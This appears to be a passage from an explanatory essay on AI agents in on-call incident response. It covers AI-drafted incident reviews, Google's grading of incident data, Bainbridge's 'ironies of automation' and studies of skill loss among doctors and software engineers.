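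Even when events are logged, someone has to choose which ones to include in the timeline. In the discussion that Salter edited, a participant praised AI for building timelines, and Allspaw asked which data it dismisses as unimportant. He said all timelines are opinionated because their authors select events in ways that make sense to them. A human author can at least explain the selection when a colleague asks. In the invented outage, the engineer's question at 2:26 might exist only in a private session with the agent. A draft written from the team's channel would then skip from the page at 2:20 to the discovery at 2:41, and the company would lose track of the dropped hypothesis.

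As a partial remedy, Palcuie's team tells Claude to insert a "todo" for a human wherever it isn't certain, and a review doesn't become official until people have resolved every todo. This directs attention to some of the weak points, but Claude can also make mistakes without flagging them, so someone who was there during the incident still has to read the whole draft.

Unchecked drafts do more damage when agents read them. Suppose an agent mistakes a lost cache for a lack of capacity, and a second model, working from a channel full of the agent's messages, records a capacity problem in the review. At the next such outage, the agent searches past incidents, finds that review and cites its own earlier mistake as added support for the same diagnosis. Palcuie says he has seen a "loss of truth" when unvetted documents spread through a company. He finds Claude's summaries of a collection of documents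 much better for planning future work when people have checked the collection first.

Google faces this problem on a larger scale because it turns incident records into data for its agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a system that reads chat messages, notes and typed commands to reconstruct what responders did and which hypotheses they considered. Google grades the resulting data as bronze (labeled automatically), silver (generated by software and calibrated against human-checked cases) or gold (verified by experts). People regularly check a varied sample of incidents so that Google can estimate how inaccurate the automatic labels are. Few companies have enough incidents for this kind of statistical checking, but any company could mark which of its reviews a responder has verified and let agents search only those.

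Google also has a model critique AI Operator's failures. After the agent misdiagnosed one incident, the critic filed a bug with a plan for improving the agent. The agent may do better next time, but engineers don't necessarily understand the service any better. Palcuie used to have less experienced engineers write reviews of incidents they had played a small part in, so that they would learn how the pieces fitted together. They found it a chore, and he now gives the job to Claude. A searchable record has some value even if nobody learned anything by writing it, so Reed goes too far in saying that companies shouldn't bother with reviews if they only want AI summaries to file away. Reed's reason is that nobody will read them.

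### Bainbridge's irony and Google's reply

People worried about losing the skills they hand to machines long before language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described factories and power plants where computers ran the process and people stood by to take over. Designers left the operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Those tasks come up when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than ordinary operation, but the operators no longer do the ordinary work that would keep them skilled.

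Bainbridge observed that without practice, operators lose both manual skills, such as adjusting a valve smoothly, and knowledge of how the process behaves. People retrieve that knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. She also noted that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills from the manual era, which their successors would never have had.

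A third difficulty affects even experts. Operators of manual plants used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without that feel. The engineer in the invented outage, who woke at 2:20 to two failing services and a finished explanation, was in a similar position.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. Cook similarly argues that operators need experience of failure to recognize when a system is close to its limits.

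Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call it "counterproductive" to try to preserve manual intervention skills that can't keep up with the scale of the work. Instead of responding to incidents, they want engineers to design agents' operating limits, select the data that tests them and govern what they may do. They argue that if AI multiplies the number of software changes by four or more, people can't handle the resulting incidents by hand, however well they practice.

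The two positions are closer than they sound if "manual intervention" means typing the command that moves traffic away from a data center. Engineers can probably forget that command without much harm, but they still need to know how to diagnose a failure, at least under Google's present arrangements. AI Operator hands an incident to a person when it can't find the cause, and experts have to judge whether a recorded diagnosis was right before it counts as gold data. Both tasks require knowledge that Bainbridge thought people acquire only through practice. Google's position would be easier to defend if agents could handle all the novel incidents too, but its own scale of autonomy puts that at the highest level, and AI Operator works at the two levels below.

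Palcuie, who describes himself as undecided on the question, adds that companies put small teams on call partly because engineers who get woken up will fix the underlying problem. If an agent handles the incidents instead, the team has less reason to make the repair that would prevent the next one. Junior engineers also miss the easy incidents that their seniors learned from.

Kalache predicts that average repair times will fall but complex incidents will take longer, because responders will be out of practice. To test this fairly, companies will have to compare equally hard incidents from before and after they adopt an AI agent. Suppose people handle 80 easy incidents that take 20 minutes each and 20 hard ones that take two hours each, for an average of 40 minutes. If an agent takes over all the easy ones, the human average triples to two hours without anybody losing skill.

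### What researchers have measured

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centers in Poland, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The centers introduced an AI system that flags suspicious spots on the video. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that each of the 19 doctors had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies.

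Detection fell by six percentage points in three months, which is alarming if the AI caused it. But the examinations were not randomly assigned, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

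| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after removal were 0.93 times the original odds, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's adjusted figure of 0.69 is outside that range, although the two studies counted different growths. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI but kept no clear benefit afterward. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

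Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss may therefore be temporary. On-call engineers are closer to the Polish doctors, because a team with an agent uses it most nights and has to manage without it when it fails. But spotting a growth on a video is a much narrower skill than working out why a service is down, so neither result is much help in estimating the size of the effect in operations.

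The closest evidence from software concerns learning skills rather than losing them. Scientific American describes a randomized trial in which Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterward, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted engineers did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. The trial was small, and a quiz right after a task can't show what people remember a year later. But it supports the concern that junior engineers might close many incidents with an agent's help and learn little from them.

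According to a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila, accountants at one firm had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time the firm took away an automated system they had used for more than a decade. The system did not use AI.

No comparable measurement seems to exist for on-call engineers. A company could make one by having its engineers diagnose recorded incidents of similar difficulty without the agent every six months, and tracking how often they find the contributing factors.

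Kalache recommends simulated outages and points to airline captains, who under US rules must train or pass a check every six months. Kalache's employer, Rootly, has helped build such a simulator, so Kalache has an interest in the advice, but Bainbridge recommended the same thing in 1983. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Kalache's own example, TransAsia flight 235, shows that training has limits. Airline crews train for engine failures more than most engineers will ever train for outages, but after one of the plane's engines lost power, the crew misidentified the problem, and the plane crashed within two minutes of the first warning.

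Bainbridge's other suggestion was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift. An on-call team could similarly handle some minor incidents by hand. Suppose four engineers share 200 incidents a year and an agent takes over 180 of them. Each engineer's practice falls from 50 incidents to 5, and those 5 are probably the hardest. If the team took back 20 of the easy ones, each engineer would get 10. At 15 extra minutes per incident, this would take the team five more hours a year, and users would wait somewhat longer for fixes. It is unknown whether 10 incidents a year are enough to stay competent.

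Reviews can also provide practice if they record what people knew at the time. A new engineer could read the invented timeline up to 2:26 and decide what to check next before reading on.
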